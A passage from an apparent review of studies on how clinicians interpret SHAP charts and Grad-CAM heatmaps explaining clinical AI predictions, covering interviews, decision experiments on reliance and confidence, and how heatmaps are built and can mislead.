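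The habit of following results over time may also explain why six of the 15 clinicians misread the rows of the counterfactual table as a series of blood tests from the same patient. Hospital records often show successive results side by side, and a table in which the measurements and the risk change together looks much like a record of a patient getting better. This mistake could be serious, because a reader could think the patient had already improved when the model had only calculated what it would predict if the patient did.

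*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports similar requests from interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units. Ten of the 14 wanted explanations to show information they could act on, such as a trend in a vital sign. One nurse saw little value in a chart that listed the length of a patient's hospital stay, because everyone knew that long stays bring more complications. Length of stay may well have been useful for the model's prediction, but the nurse wanted to learn something new about the patient.

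Cut-offs also came up in the German interviews, though not in relation to SHAP. One cardiologist liked the two-measurement rule because it gave "cut-offs I can keep at hand" for deciding when to look more closely. The rule's limits describe only when this model predicts a high risk. Using them to decide whom to examine is less dangerous than using them to decide whom to treat, but a clinician who remembers them for later patients is using a description of one prediction as a general clinical threshold. Four clinicians found the rule unclear, and Haas and colleagues mention uncertainty about where its limits came from.

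### Checking the scores against expectation

Experienced clinicians have a good idea of which measurements should matter, so they compare a chart with what they expect. Ten of the 15 clinicians told Haas and colleagues that the SHAP chart agreed with their judgement. One cardiologist said that NT-proBNP was at the top, as expected. But two senior cardiologists had already checked that the case and its explanations were clinically plausible, so the agreement isn't surprising, and the interviews can't show how clinicians would have reacted to a chart that looked wrong.

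Nine clinicians also answered positively when asked what they could learn from the SHAP chart about the accuracy of the prediction, although a SHAP chart contains no information about accuracy. Some of them may have thought the prediction was right because the chart matched their own views.

Röber and colleagues argue that simple charts could encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. A short list of scores may leave out details that would have raised doubts, and a clinician who sees the scores they expected has little reason to look for those details. The argument is plausible, and they cite other research on confirmation bias in people who use technology, but none of the clinicians they quote describes being misled in this way.

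A patient with low blood pressure and a raised lactate could have sepsis or internal bleeding. In either case, a sepsis model's feature-importance chart might show long bars for both findings. A doctor who already suspects sepsis would see two familiar signs at the top of the chart and might stop thinking about bleeding. The chart would have added no evidence for sepsis, since the doctor already knew about both findings and they fit either diagnosis.

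Some Dutch clinicians found feature-importance scores quick to read, but one asked whether such a decision could really be that simple, and another found it almost "not believable". Röber and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors might ignore a simple chart for this reason. Their doubt is reasonable because a single bar can hide how a model combines features. But it could also lead them to dismiss a good prediction because its explanation is too short.

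### When two explanations disagree

Rahman tested the role of expectations more directly by showing clinicians two explanations of each alert, produced by different methods. The alerts came from a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's vital signs will set off a hospital's early-warning score. Each explanation listed three main factors. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the warning, but the second method didn't list it. For another patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

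The clinicians generally weren't troubled by the disagreement as long as the alert was right. One nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was poor, and then work out what was wrong with the patient. A doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence can lead to the same conclusion. But the clinicians preferred explanations that matched their own thinking, and 12 of the 14 linked that match to trust. A few said a factor that seemed out of place could confuse them or make them less certain.

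The clinicians' tolerance of strange explanations makes sense if an explanation is only a prompt to examine the patient. But it may not carry over to practice, because both alerts in the exercise were correct. On a ward, nobody yet knows whether an alert is right, so a clinician can't overlook a strange explanation on the grounds that the alert is correct.

The exercise also shows how easily researchers can confuse the basis of a model's prediction with what later happens to the patient. The researchers judged the explanations partly by whether they named the vital sign that later set off the warning. But a model might correctly predict a fall in blood pressure from a rising heart rate several hours earlier. An accurate explanation of that prediction would rank heart rate first, and the researchers would count it as a mismatch.

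Clinicians don't always know the features well enough to use them to check a prediction. Thirteen clinicians in Austria, Germany and Italy looked at a SHAP chart for an imaginary patient and a planned tool that would detect cachexia, a severe wasting of muscle and often fat, in people with lung cancer. The features were measurements of organs, muscles and fat taken from scans. Most of the clinicians recognised the names, but ten said they couldn't use the features to judge whether the prediction was sound. The two who said they could were nuclear medicine specialists, who work with such scans but usually don't treat the patients, so the explanation was of little use to the doctors who would have to discuss the result with patients.

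### Agreeing with wrong predictions

In the Italian study, each of the ten doctors assessed ten patients with COVID-19, whom two models had assigned either to hospital or to care at home. Bergomi and colleagues chose the cases so that five of the ten predictions each doctor saw were wrong. The doctors knew that some were wrong but still agreed with 86% of the predictions on average.

The doctors agreed with the prediction in 86 of 100 assessments. Even if they agreed with all 50 correct predictions, they must also have agreed with at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%. The two doctors who thought aloud each agreed with nine of their ten predictions, so each accepted at least four wrong ones. One of them spent longer looking at the patients' data in these cases but did not disagree more often.

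These figures are worrying, but they don't measure how far SHAP misleads doctors, because everyone saw the SHAP chart, the decision tree and a third explanation before answering, and no group worked without explanations. The doctors also didn't record their own decisions first, so some may have reached the same wrong answer on their own. Experiments that compare decisions under different displays, discussed next, can show whether the errors came from SHAP, another explanation or the doctors' own judgment.

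Bergomi and colleagues counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. But a patient whom doctors sent home in 2020 might reasonably have stayed in hospital, and the think-aloud sessions suggested that many of the mispredicted cases were borderline. Agreeing with the model in such a case is less serious than overlooking an obvious mistake.

### What changes with familiarity

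The clinicians in these studies looked at prototypes or research tools. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, instead interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses who had used a sepsis alert in their daily work for at least six months. The alert, TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), was part of the electronic health record at a community hospital in the northeastern United States.

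TREWS listed the patient's measurements and put a star beside those that mattered most to the prediction. The software chose them by replacing each value with the population average and calculating how much the predicted risk changed. Clinicians didn't see the scores, so they couldn't mistake them for shares of the risk. But the software ranked the changes by size alone, so a starred value could have either raised or lowered the predicted risk.

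Clinicians had little time to explore these details. None of them fully understood the model, and they didn't think knowing how it reached a result in an individual case would change their decisions. They had learned to trust the alert by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing from colleagues and reading about how researchers had tested it. They also examined the patient themselves and relied on their own judgement when they disagreed with the alert.

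Rahman also concludes from the Australian interviews that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once clinicians know how well it performs. Junior staff may also need them more than senior staff. The prediction is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Eleven of the 14 clinicians said trust depends on repeated use and good results, but only two raised experience as a reason for needing explanations more or less. None had worked with an AI-based decision tool, so they were imagining how their needs would change.

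The TREWS interviews come closer to showing the effect of familiarity, since these clinicians had used the alert on real patients. But Henry and colleagues didn't interview them when the system was new, so the stars may have become less useful over time, or they may never have helped busy staff much. Some of the researchers had worked on TREWS, and clinicians may have been reluctant to criticise it in front of them. A better test would be to interview the same clinicians in their first week of using the system and again six months later.

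The TREWS model had learned how combinations of measurements and medical history relate to the risk of sepsis. But after six months of use, some clinicians still thought it checked whether measurements had passed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous sepsis alert had done. The mistake was understandable, especially because TREWS sent alerts only after a sign of organ damage. But it could lead a clinician to think that a star beside a lactate result means the lactate has passed a danger level, when the model may have starred a normal result because of the patient's other findings.

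Clinicians get feedback on the alerts in their daily work, because they usually find out whether a patient has sepsis. They rarely get feedback on how they read the explanation. A doctor who misunderstands a star but treats the patient correctly has no way of discovering the mistake.

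## Experiments on how the scores change decisions

A vignette experiment can show whether a chart changes what doctors decide, which the Italian study could not. Doctors make decisions about written or simulated cases, and researchers change what the screen shows while keeping the cases and the model's advice the same. If the decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the display caused the difference.

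Few researchers test how feature-importance scores change clinicians' decisions. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* reviewed 62 studies, and only 18 of them explicitly reported clinical validation through feedback from physicians, which is much easier to collect than data on their decisions.

Papers tend to conflate four outcomes: whether doctors understand the chart, whether they trust the model, whether they accept its advice, and whether they decide correctly. A doctor could misread a SHAP chart, trust the model because of the misreading, follow its advice, and still treat the patient well because the advice happened to be good. If an experiment measured only trust or acceptance, the chart would appear to have worked.

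### Measuring the pull of advice

In many of these experiments, the doctor makes a first estimate, sees the advice and then makes a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the doctor covers:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}$$

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice. If a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood, sees a model recommend 6 and then orders 5, the weight of advice is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75. Staying at 2 units would score 0, and ordering 6 would score 1. If the first estimate already equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined. A group's average doesn't show how individual doctors responded. It is 0.5 when half of them ignore the advice and half adopt it completely, and also when everyone goes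 halfway.

People usually give advice less weight than their own opinion. In one set of experiments, participants estimating the number of infected cattle in Britain mostly moved only 20% to 30% of the way towards other people's estimates. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, tested whether British general practitioners (GPs) would treat an algorithm the same way. The GPs estimated the risk of bowel cancer in hypothetical patients, then could revise their estimates after seeing those of QCancer, an established risk calculator. On average, they gave their own estimate and QCancer's equal weight. Doctors may therefore move about halfway towards an algorithm's estimate even when it comes without feature-importance scores.

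### Ordering blood before surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) describes the clearest experiment on whether a SHAP chart increases the effect of a model's advice on clinicians' decisions. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made a decision about each patient, saw the model's advice and decided again. The display showed the model's result alone, with SHAP scores, or with SHAP scores and a clinical interpretation. Each display came with six vignettes, and the researchers varied the order to balance out the effects of practice.

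The researchers report the weight of advice by seniority. In this table, the number of clinicians in each group is derived from the usability averages, and the bottom row gives the average across groups, weighted by group size.

| Clinicians | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (11) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows (9) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
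| Residents (43) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| All (63) | about 0.50 | about 0.61 | about 0.73 |

When shown only the model's result, these clinicians moved about halfway toward it, as the British GPs had. Adding the SHAP scores moved them roughly another tenth of the way, and adding the clinical interpretation moved them about a tenth more.

Faculty, the most senior group, gave the bare result the least weight and changed the most when they saw SHAP scores. Perhaps experienced doctors want a reason before they give up their own judgement. But only 11 faculty took part, and their results varied widely. The published tests compare the three displays only within each group, so they don't show whether faculty responded more strongly than residents. The change among the nine fellows wasn't statistically significant.

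Average trust also rose, from about 26 points with the result-only display to 29 with SHAP and 31 with the clinical interpretation. Usability, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 60.3 to 68.5 and 72.7. Satisfaction with the explanation rose from about 19 points to 27 and 32, but the first increase means little because the result-only display had no explanation to rate.

In the usability questionnaire, clinicians rated how strongly they agreed that the system had too much inconsistency. Average agreement fell from 2.5 to 2.0 out of 5 when the display included SHAP scores, and to 1.8 with the clinical interpretation. A SHAP chart doesn't make a model's predictions more consistent, so the clinicians may have rated the model more favorably because of how its output was presented.

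### Whether the extra acceptance was deserved

Following advice more closely improves decisions only if the advice is good enough to justify it. Suppose the surgeon who first planned 2 units has a patient who will need 4, and the model recommends 6. Moving halfway toward the recommendation would give the right order. If the surgeon adopts it completely, the order will be 2 units too high, an error as large as the original one, even though the weight of advice is a perfect 1.

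The best weight depends on how large the doctor's errors and the model's errors usually are. If neither is biased and the errors are unrelated, the weight that gives the most accurate final estimate is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_m^2}$$

where *σ_d* is the typical size of the doctor's error and *σ_m* that of the model's. When the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. When the model's errors are half as large, it is 0.8. The 0.50 that clinicians gave the bare result would therefore be ideal if they were as accurate as the model, and the 0.73 they gave the fullest display would be ideal if their errors were about 1.6 times as large as the model's.

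Adding a chart doesn't change the model's accuracy. If an acceptance of 0.50 was about right for the bare result, the SHAP scores led clinicians to rely on the model too much, but if 0.73 was about right, they had been relying on it too little. The blood-product experiment can't show which is true, because it measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability.

A chart could justify a change in the weight doctors give a model's advice if it helped them tell good advice from bad. The weight of advice should then rise when the model is right and fall when it is wrong. If half the advice was good, and the weight rose from 0.5 to 0.8 for good advice and fell from 0.5 to 0.2 for bad advice, the average would stay at 0.5. A very useful chart might therefore not change average acceptance. Average acceptance would rise if the chart only made doctors more willing to follow the advice, whether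 or not it was right.

Comparing clinicians' decisions with a standard can help, provided the standard is independent of the algorithm. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, gave 157 GPs 20 vignettes of patients who might have bowel cancer. After seeing the algorithm's risk estimate, the GPs changed how inclined they were to refer 26% of the time and reversed their decision 3% of the time. Their decisions also became more consistent with British guidance, which sets the referral threshold at a 3% risk. But the researchers had used QCancer to design the vignettes, so moving towards the algorithm was almost bound to look like moving towards the guidance. The experiment couldn't show what the GPs would do when the algorithm was wrong.

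The blood-product experiment also does not show whether the SHAP scores themselves persuaded the clinicians or whether any professional-looking chart would have done so. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used a placebo to separate these possibilities in a different task. They asked 796 online workers to pick the more accurate of two models that predicted the price of holiday rentals. Some workers saw SHAP scores, and others saw bars of random length. The SHAP group chose correctly 61.6% of the time and the placebo group 54.8%, a difference of 6.8 percentage points. Comparing SHAP only with a coin toss would have put its benefit at 11.6 points. A study could run the same check on clinicians by showing some of them shuffled scores beside a blood order.

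### Earlier experiments with little or no effect

The increase in acceptance is surprising because experiments published in 2023 had found that feature-importance scores made little difference. In the largest, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor for patients with sepsis, whose data came from real records. The doctors saw only the data for some patients, and for others they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, the dose recommended by the AI Clinician, or that dose with a list of five important features.

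The researchers compared the doses doctors chose after seeing each display with the doses other doctors had chosen for the same patient from the data alone. The AI's recommendation clearly changed the doses, but adding the feature list did not increase the effect. The recommendation alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, and the recommendation with the feature list shifted it by 85 ml an hour. The vasopressor dose shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with either display.

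This measure isn't a weight of advice, because the doctors saw the advice before choosing a dose, so they had no first estimate to move from, and the researchers counted shifts in either direction the same way. The comparison between the two AI displays is still fair, and it shows no sign that the feature list made the advice more persuasive.

Ignoring the list of features when choosing a dose was sensible. As in Sivaraman and colleagues' study of the same model, the list explained how the model had grouped the patient, not why it recommended the dose. It showed the five features on which the patient was closest to the group's average. Some doctors also commented that the features didn't seem physiologically plausible.

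GPs reacted in much the same way to a chart of relative weights. In a 2023 experiment by Pálfi, Arora and colleagues, the chart showed how heavily QCancer weighted each of the patient's features, based on the coefficients of its regression model. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* that the chart improved neither the GPs' trust in the algorithm nor their use of it. Pálfi and colleagues suspected that the GPs had found the chart hard to understand.

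Rago and colleagues followed up that suspicion with 69 British medical students. The students saw explanations of QCancer's predictions, including SHAP charts, and chose one of four descriptions of what the percentages meant. About a quarter of their answers for SHAP were right, which is what guessing would produce. One of the wrong options was "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature", the same misreading that treats 57% as a share of the risk. Yet 86% of the students correctly named the most important feature in at least three of the four explanations they saw. The correct description of SHAP was vague, referring to "representative importance" under different configurations of the other features, so some students may have rejected its wording, but people can evidently identify the most important feature without knowing what its score means.

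Several differences could explain why SHAP scores affected blood orders when similar displays had no effect on sepsis doses or cancer referrals. Clinicians who have just written down a first estimate have to decide whether to change it, which may make them pay more attention to any reason on the screen. The best treatment for sepsis is also very uncertain, and intensive-care doctors may have firmer habits. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the AI's recommendation may have already persuaded everyone who could be persuaded. In the blood-product experiment, clinicians who saw only the AI's result moved, on average, halfway from their first estimate to the AI's, which left room for an explanation to move them further. No single experiment has varied these conditions, so the 2025 result shows that SHAP scores can increase acceptance, but not that they usually do.

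### When the model is wrong

To measure overreliance, researchers have to give participants some bad advice. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues did this in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), using CORONET, a tool that helps staff decide whether to admit a patient who has both cancer and COVID-19. Twenty-three doctors, nurses and other professionals made decisions about ten invented patients. They saw a score from 0 to 3 and a recommendation for each patient, and for the last five they also saw a chart of SHAP scores and a plot showing where the patient fell among earlier patients.

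CORONET estimates only how severe COVID-19 is likely to be, so the researchers included two patients whom the tool would recommend sending home even though they needed admission because of their cancer treatment. Daniel had failing kidneys and a dangerous reaction to the rapid breakdown of his tumour after chemotherapy. Christine had recently had chemotherapy, which can leave patients vulnerable to severe infection.

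| Patient | Display | Followed the wrong advice | Correctly chose admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | Score only | 15 of 23 (65%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Christine | Score with SHAP chart and plot | 11 of 23 (48%) | 12 of 23 (52%) |

Participants decided correctly almost 90% of the time when the tool was right, but much less often for Daniel and Christine. This suggests that many followed the tool too readily. However, the right decision in both cases depended on spotting a complication unrelated to COVID-19, which some participants might have missed without any advice. Nobody assessed these patients unaided, so the experiment can't separate overreliance from ordinary error.

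The study also can't show whether the SHAP chart helped. Four more people were right about Christine than about Daniel, but that could be because the patients differed or because everyone saw Christine later in the study. More fundamentally, a SHAP chart can show only the features the model uses. If chemotherapy isn't one of them, it has no bar, and a careful reader could still conclude that Christine was safe to go home unless they knew the model left it out.

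Participants who agreed with the tool took a median of 38 seconds with the explanation and 48 seconds without it. Wysocki and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias, in which the chart reassures people who already agree. That is possible, but participants may also have been faster because the explained cases always came second, when they were more familiar with the task. Those who disagreed with the tool took longer with the explanation, 84 seconds compared with 61 without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance. It is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that explanations made people think harder before overruling the tool.

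Another experiment with deliberately bad advice had a similar result. Nagendran and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues of a tool for choosing antidepressants, in which explanations didn't keep clinicians from being misled by the bad recommendations. Experiments with image heatmaps have also tested wrong advice, but heatmaps have to be read differently from numerical scores.

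Newer experiments use physical simulations with a mannequin instead of written cases. Sepsis treatment has no single right dose, so the researchers have to decide in advance which recommendations would be dangerous. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, three doctors designed six cases, and colleagues who tried them out agreed with 93% of the labels marking recommendations as safe or unsafe. This is a good way to define bad advice when experts disagree about the ideal treatment.

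In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a 2025 simulation, physicians changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion. Changing a dose towards a safe suggestion may be wise, so this total doesn't measure overreliance. It is more useful to compare responses to safe and unsafe advice, and to displays with and without scores. The physicians who missed the most unsafe recommendations tended to have started with unusual doses, although this relationship wasn't statistically significant. If it is real, the doctors who most need a second opinion may also be the least able to recognise unsafe advice.

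### More confidence without more accuracy

The largest recent experiment comes from outside medicine. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five data sets on payment fraud, credit, income and the health of pregnant women. Each reviewer saw a model's risk score and decided whether the case was a risk. Some cases had no explanation. The others had a bar chart of the four largest feature-importance scores, calculated by one of eight versions of the Shapley method, and short automatic phrases such as "Age value of 70 is high". All eight versions used the same layout, so any difference between them came from the scores.

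The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to having no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

| How the software fills in a missing feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in the range, equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
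| Values from real records (marginal, or interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values from real records, drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar records (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from records with a chosen range of predictions | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version of the explanation reliably changed accuracy, but several raised confidence. If reviewers without an explanation felt strongly confident about 30% of their decisions, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to about 40%. The versions people found clearest weren't the ones that made them most confident, so easier reading alone can't explain the extra confidence.

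The accuracy results are too imprecise to establish that there was no gain. For the conditional version, the odds ratio likely lies between about 0.7 and 1.4. If reviewers were right 70% of the time without an explanation, this range would allow for accuracy between 61% and 77% with one. The experiment rules out a very large improvement, but it could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

All eight ratios for decision confidence are above 1, but some are so close to 1 that chance could account for them, although Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence". One of these is the ratio for the interventional version, which the Sepsis ImmunoScore uses. The choice of baseline, which few clinicians see, may therefore affect how confident a chart makes them.

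Confidence matters because it affects what clinicians do next. Suppose a doctor makes 100 decisions, 80 of them correct, and asks a colleague about every case she feels unsure about. Without a chart, she feels sure about 50 cases, of which 5 are wrong. With a chart, she still gets 80 right but feels sure about 65, of which 8 are wrong, so three more mistakes reach patients unchecked. The same would apply if feeling sure led her to order fewer tests or return to the bedside less often.

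As the model's errors grew, the reviewers' confidence fell much less than their accuracy, so they often felt sure when they shouldn't have. For each step up in the size of the model's error, the odds that a reviewer decided correctly fell by 81%, but the odds of reporting higher confidence fell by only 20%. Some of the lost accuracy probably came from cases that were hard for both the model and the reviewers, not from overreliance.

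It's uncertain whether clinicians would respond the same way. Of the 37 participants, 25 were already familiar with Shapley values, which many clinicians have never heard of. But clinicians know much more about the features and can examine the patient. Sivaraman and colleagues' intensive-care clinicians did report more confidence in their decisions when they saw a SHAP chart. In the blood-product experiment, agreement with "I felt very confident using the system" rose from 2.8 to 3.3 out of 5 with SHAP, although this measures confidence in using the system rather than in a decision. Among Wysocki and colleagues' participants, by contrast, 22% felt more reassured with the explanation and 35% felt less reassured.

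Explanations can also improve the match between confidence and accuracy. DHInsights, a trade publication, reports on a 2026 study in which physicians received explanations written by a large language model. Their diagnoses weren't significantly more accurate than with the AI's prediction alone, but they were better at judging when they were right. The finding shows that explanations needn't make doctors overconfident, though SHAP scores may not have the same benefit. Prose can give a reason that a physician can check against medical knowledge, which a bar in a SHAP chart rarely does.

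### How the four outcomes come apart

Across all the clinicians in the blood-product experiment, those who trusted the model more also tended to accept more of its advice. It would be easy to conclude that raising trust raises acceptance. The results by department don't fit this so neatly:

| Department | Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
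| Emergency (14) | Trust | 24.5 | 29.3 | 31.4 |
| Emergency (14) | Weight of advice | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Surgical (20) | Trust | 25.1 | 29.0 | 30.9 |
| Surgical (20) | Weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Trust rose almost as much among the surgical clinicians as among the emergency clinicians, but the surgical clinicians hardly changed their orders. Surgeons may know from experience how much blood their operations need, and so see less reason to revise an order even when they like the system. The groups are small, but a hospital that tested the displays only with a trust questionnaire would have expected orders to change about as much in both departments.

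Nagendran and colleagues found a similar gap between opinions and behaviour. The doctors in their study rated the feature list's usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and those who rated it higher didn't follow the explained advice more closely. The researchers conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to test explanations on clinical experts. The blood-product experiment suggests that this is too broad, since ratings and acceptance were correlated overall. But a correlation across a whole group can't replace observing what people decide.

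Whether clinicians accept advice is an equally poor guide to whether it is correct. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians agreed with 63% of an AI's advice when they saw how much each feature had contributed to it, and with 76% when they saw examples instead. The higher agreement favors examples only if the additional advice that clinicians accepted was correct. Another group agreed with the Centor score, a standard checklist for strep throat, 42% of the time, but both the source of the advice and its display were different for that group.

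Set side by side, the main experiments leave different gaps:

| Experiment | Comprehension | Trust or confidence | Acceptance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood products | Not tested | Rose | Rose | Not measured |
| Nagendran and colleagues | Not tested | Low ratings for the feature list | No added effect | No agreed right dose |
| Wysocki and colleagues | Self-rated, no clear change | No clear change | Followed wrong advice in about half of cases or more | Effect of the chart unclear |
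| Rago and colleagues | Near chance for SHAP | Self-rated | Not tested | Not tested |
| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | Clarity ratings only | Confidence rose with some versions | Not reported | No reliable change |

None of these experiments tested comprehension using questions with right and wrong answers and also measured whether the same people made correct decisions, so it is unknown how often a misread score leads to a wrong decision. A doctor who mistakes a long lactate bar for a causal effect may still give the same treatment as a colleague who reads it correctly, because both follow the same guideline. Another doctor may understand the chart but follow bad advice because the ward is busy.

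An experiment could test whether clinicians over-rely on a model's advice because they misread its scores. Clinicians would receive a mixture of good and bad advice, with some seeing only the prediction, some seeing real SHAP scores and some seeing shuffled ones. After each decision, the researchers would ask whether changing the top feature would help the patient. If overreliance was concentrated among the clinicians who wrongly said yes, misreading would be a likely cause, and teaching people to read the chart might prevent some errors. If it was equally common among those who answered correctly, better reading alone probably wouldn't help.

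## Heatmaps on medical images

The charts in the experiments so far name the feature beside each score. An X-ray or scan is made up of thousands of pixels without useful names, so software usually shows their scores by colouring the image. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, these heatmaps are the most widely used kind of explanation in radiology. Readers can easily mistake a red patch over part of a lung for the disease itself.

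### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most common heatmap methods. It works on convolutional neural networks, which detect small patterns in an image and combine them, layer by layer, into larger ones. Each layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps. A feature map records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image.

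Suppose a model has given a chest X-ray a score for pneumonia. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from the network's last convolutional layer and goes through five steps:

1. It calculates how fast the pneumonia score would change if the value in each cell of each map rose slightly. This rate is the gradient.
2. It averages the gradients across each map, which gives the map a single weight.
3. It multiplies every map by its weight and adds the maps together, cell by cell.
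4. It replaces negative totals with zero.
5. It enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and turns the values into colours.

The first four steps are

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

where *y* is the pneumonia score, *A* with the index *k* is the *k*th feature map, *i* and *j* are the row and column of a cell, *Z* is the number of cells, and *α* is the weight. A tiny example with two maps and four cells shows what happens to the evidence:

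| Part of the image | Map 1 (weight 0.5) | Map 2 (weight −0.25) | Total | Value in the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Upper right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower left | 2 | 8 | −1 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two lower cells look the same in the finished heatmap, although the lower left contains a pattern that counted against pneumonia and the lower right contains neither pattern. A SHAP chart would show the lower left cell as a bar in the opposite colour. Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because they probably belong to other categories, and because the maps located objects better without them. A clinician who sees no colour over a region therefore can't tell whether it had no effect on the model's pneumonia score or lowered it.

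### What enlarging and colouring add

In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last layer's maps had 14 × 14 cells. On an X-ray covering 35 cm of the chest, each cell would be 2.5 cm wide, and a nodule 1 cm across would fill about an eighth of it. The heatmap looks smooth because software interpolates between the cells. If one cell has a value of 10 and its neighbour 0, the software colours the point halfway between them as a 5, although the network produced no value for that point. The edge of a coloured patch is therefore a poor guide to the edge of a lesion.

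Smoothness may also make a map more persuasive. Haas and colleagues describe a survey in which 26 clinicians, eight of them radiologists, compared Grad-CAM with LIME on chest X-rays. The clinicians generally preferred Grad-CAM because it seemed more coherent and accurate and showed more visual detail. The survey recorded only how accurate the maps seemed to them.

Colour scaling can mislead even more, because software commonly rescales each map so that its own highest value gets the strongest colour. If one patient's map peaks at 2 and another's at only 0.02, both peaks appear equally red. A reader therefore can't compare colours between patients.

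The cut-off for showing colour also affects how much of the image is marked. Suppose five neighbouring regions have values of 100, 60, 40, 20 and 10. A cut-off at 15% of the maximum marks four of them, while a cut-off at 50% marks two. Selvaraju and colleagues used the 15% cut-off to draw boxes around objects. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* (2024), on signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, includes heatmaps from a second method, XRAI, that show only regions at or above the 70th percentile of strength. If the software ranks the regions within each image, about 30% of every X-ray is coloured, whether or not the patient is ill. The paper includes such maps for five correct detections and five false alarms.

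Heatmap colours have no fixed meaning. One figure in the Grad-CAM paper marks strong evidence in red in some panels and in blue in others.

### A marked place is not a named finding

At best, a heatmap shows which parts of the image the model's output was sensitive to. It doesn't show which finding the model detected there, or whether the model was right about it. A red patch at the base of the right lung could reflect pneumonia, fluid, a rib or the tip of a tube. A radiologist who sees possible pneumonia in that area may assume the model detected it too, even though the heatmap shows only the location.

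In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat too slightly for people to notice. The network then assigned a probability above 99.99% to "airliner" and probabilities near zero to the dog and the cat. Yet the heatmap for "dog" still highlighted the dog.

"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" presents it as a strength that the method's heatmaps still located the objects in an image after the image was altered to fool the network. This is also a warning for clinicians, because Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each diagnosis. A pneumonia map could mark the diseased part of a lung even though the model gives pneumonia a very low probability. A highlighted area in the right place is therefore no evidence that the model reached the right diagnosis.

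A Grad-CAM heatmap shows only approximately which parts of an image the network's score is sensitive to. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images, one patch at a time, and measured how much the score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM values was 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The three rival methods had correlations of 0.17 to 0.22, so Grad-CAM did best, but all four correlations were weak.

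### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

Researchers can test whether a heatmap shows where the disease is by comparing it with an expert's drawing. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) did this for seven heatmap methods and ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and lung lesions. Two radiologists outlined each finding on the test X-rays, and three others did the same independently to show how closely the two groups agreed.

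The main measure was the area marked by both the heatmap and the radiologists, divided by the total area marked by either. If the heatmap marks six squares, the radiologists mark four, and two squares are in both, the score is 2 / 8 = 0.25. A second, more lenient measure counted a hit if the heatmap's strongest point fell inside the radiologists' outline.

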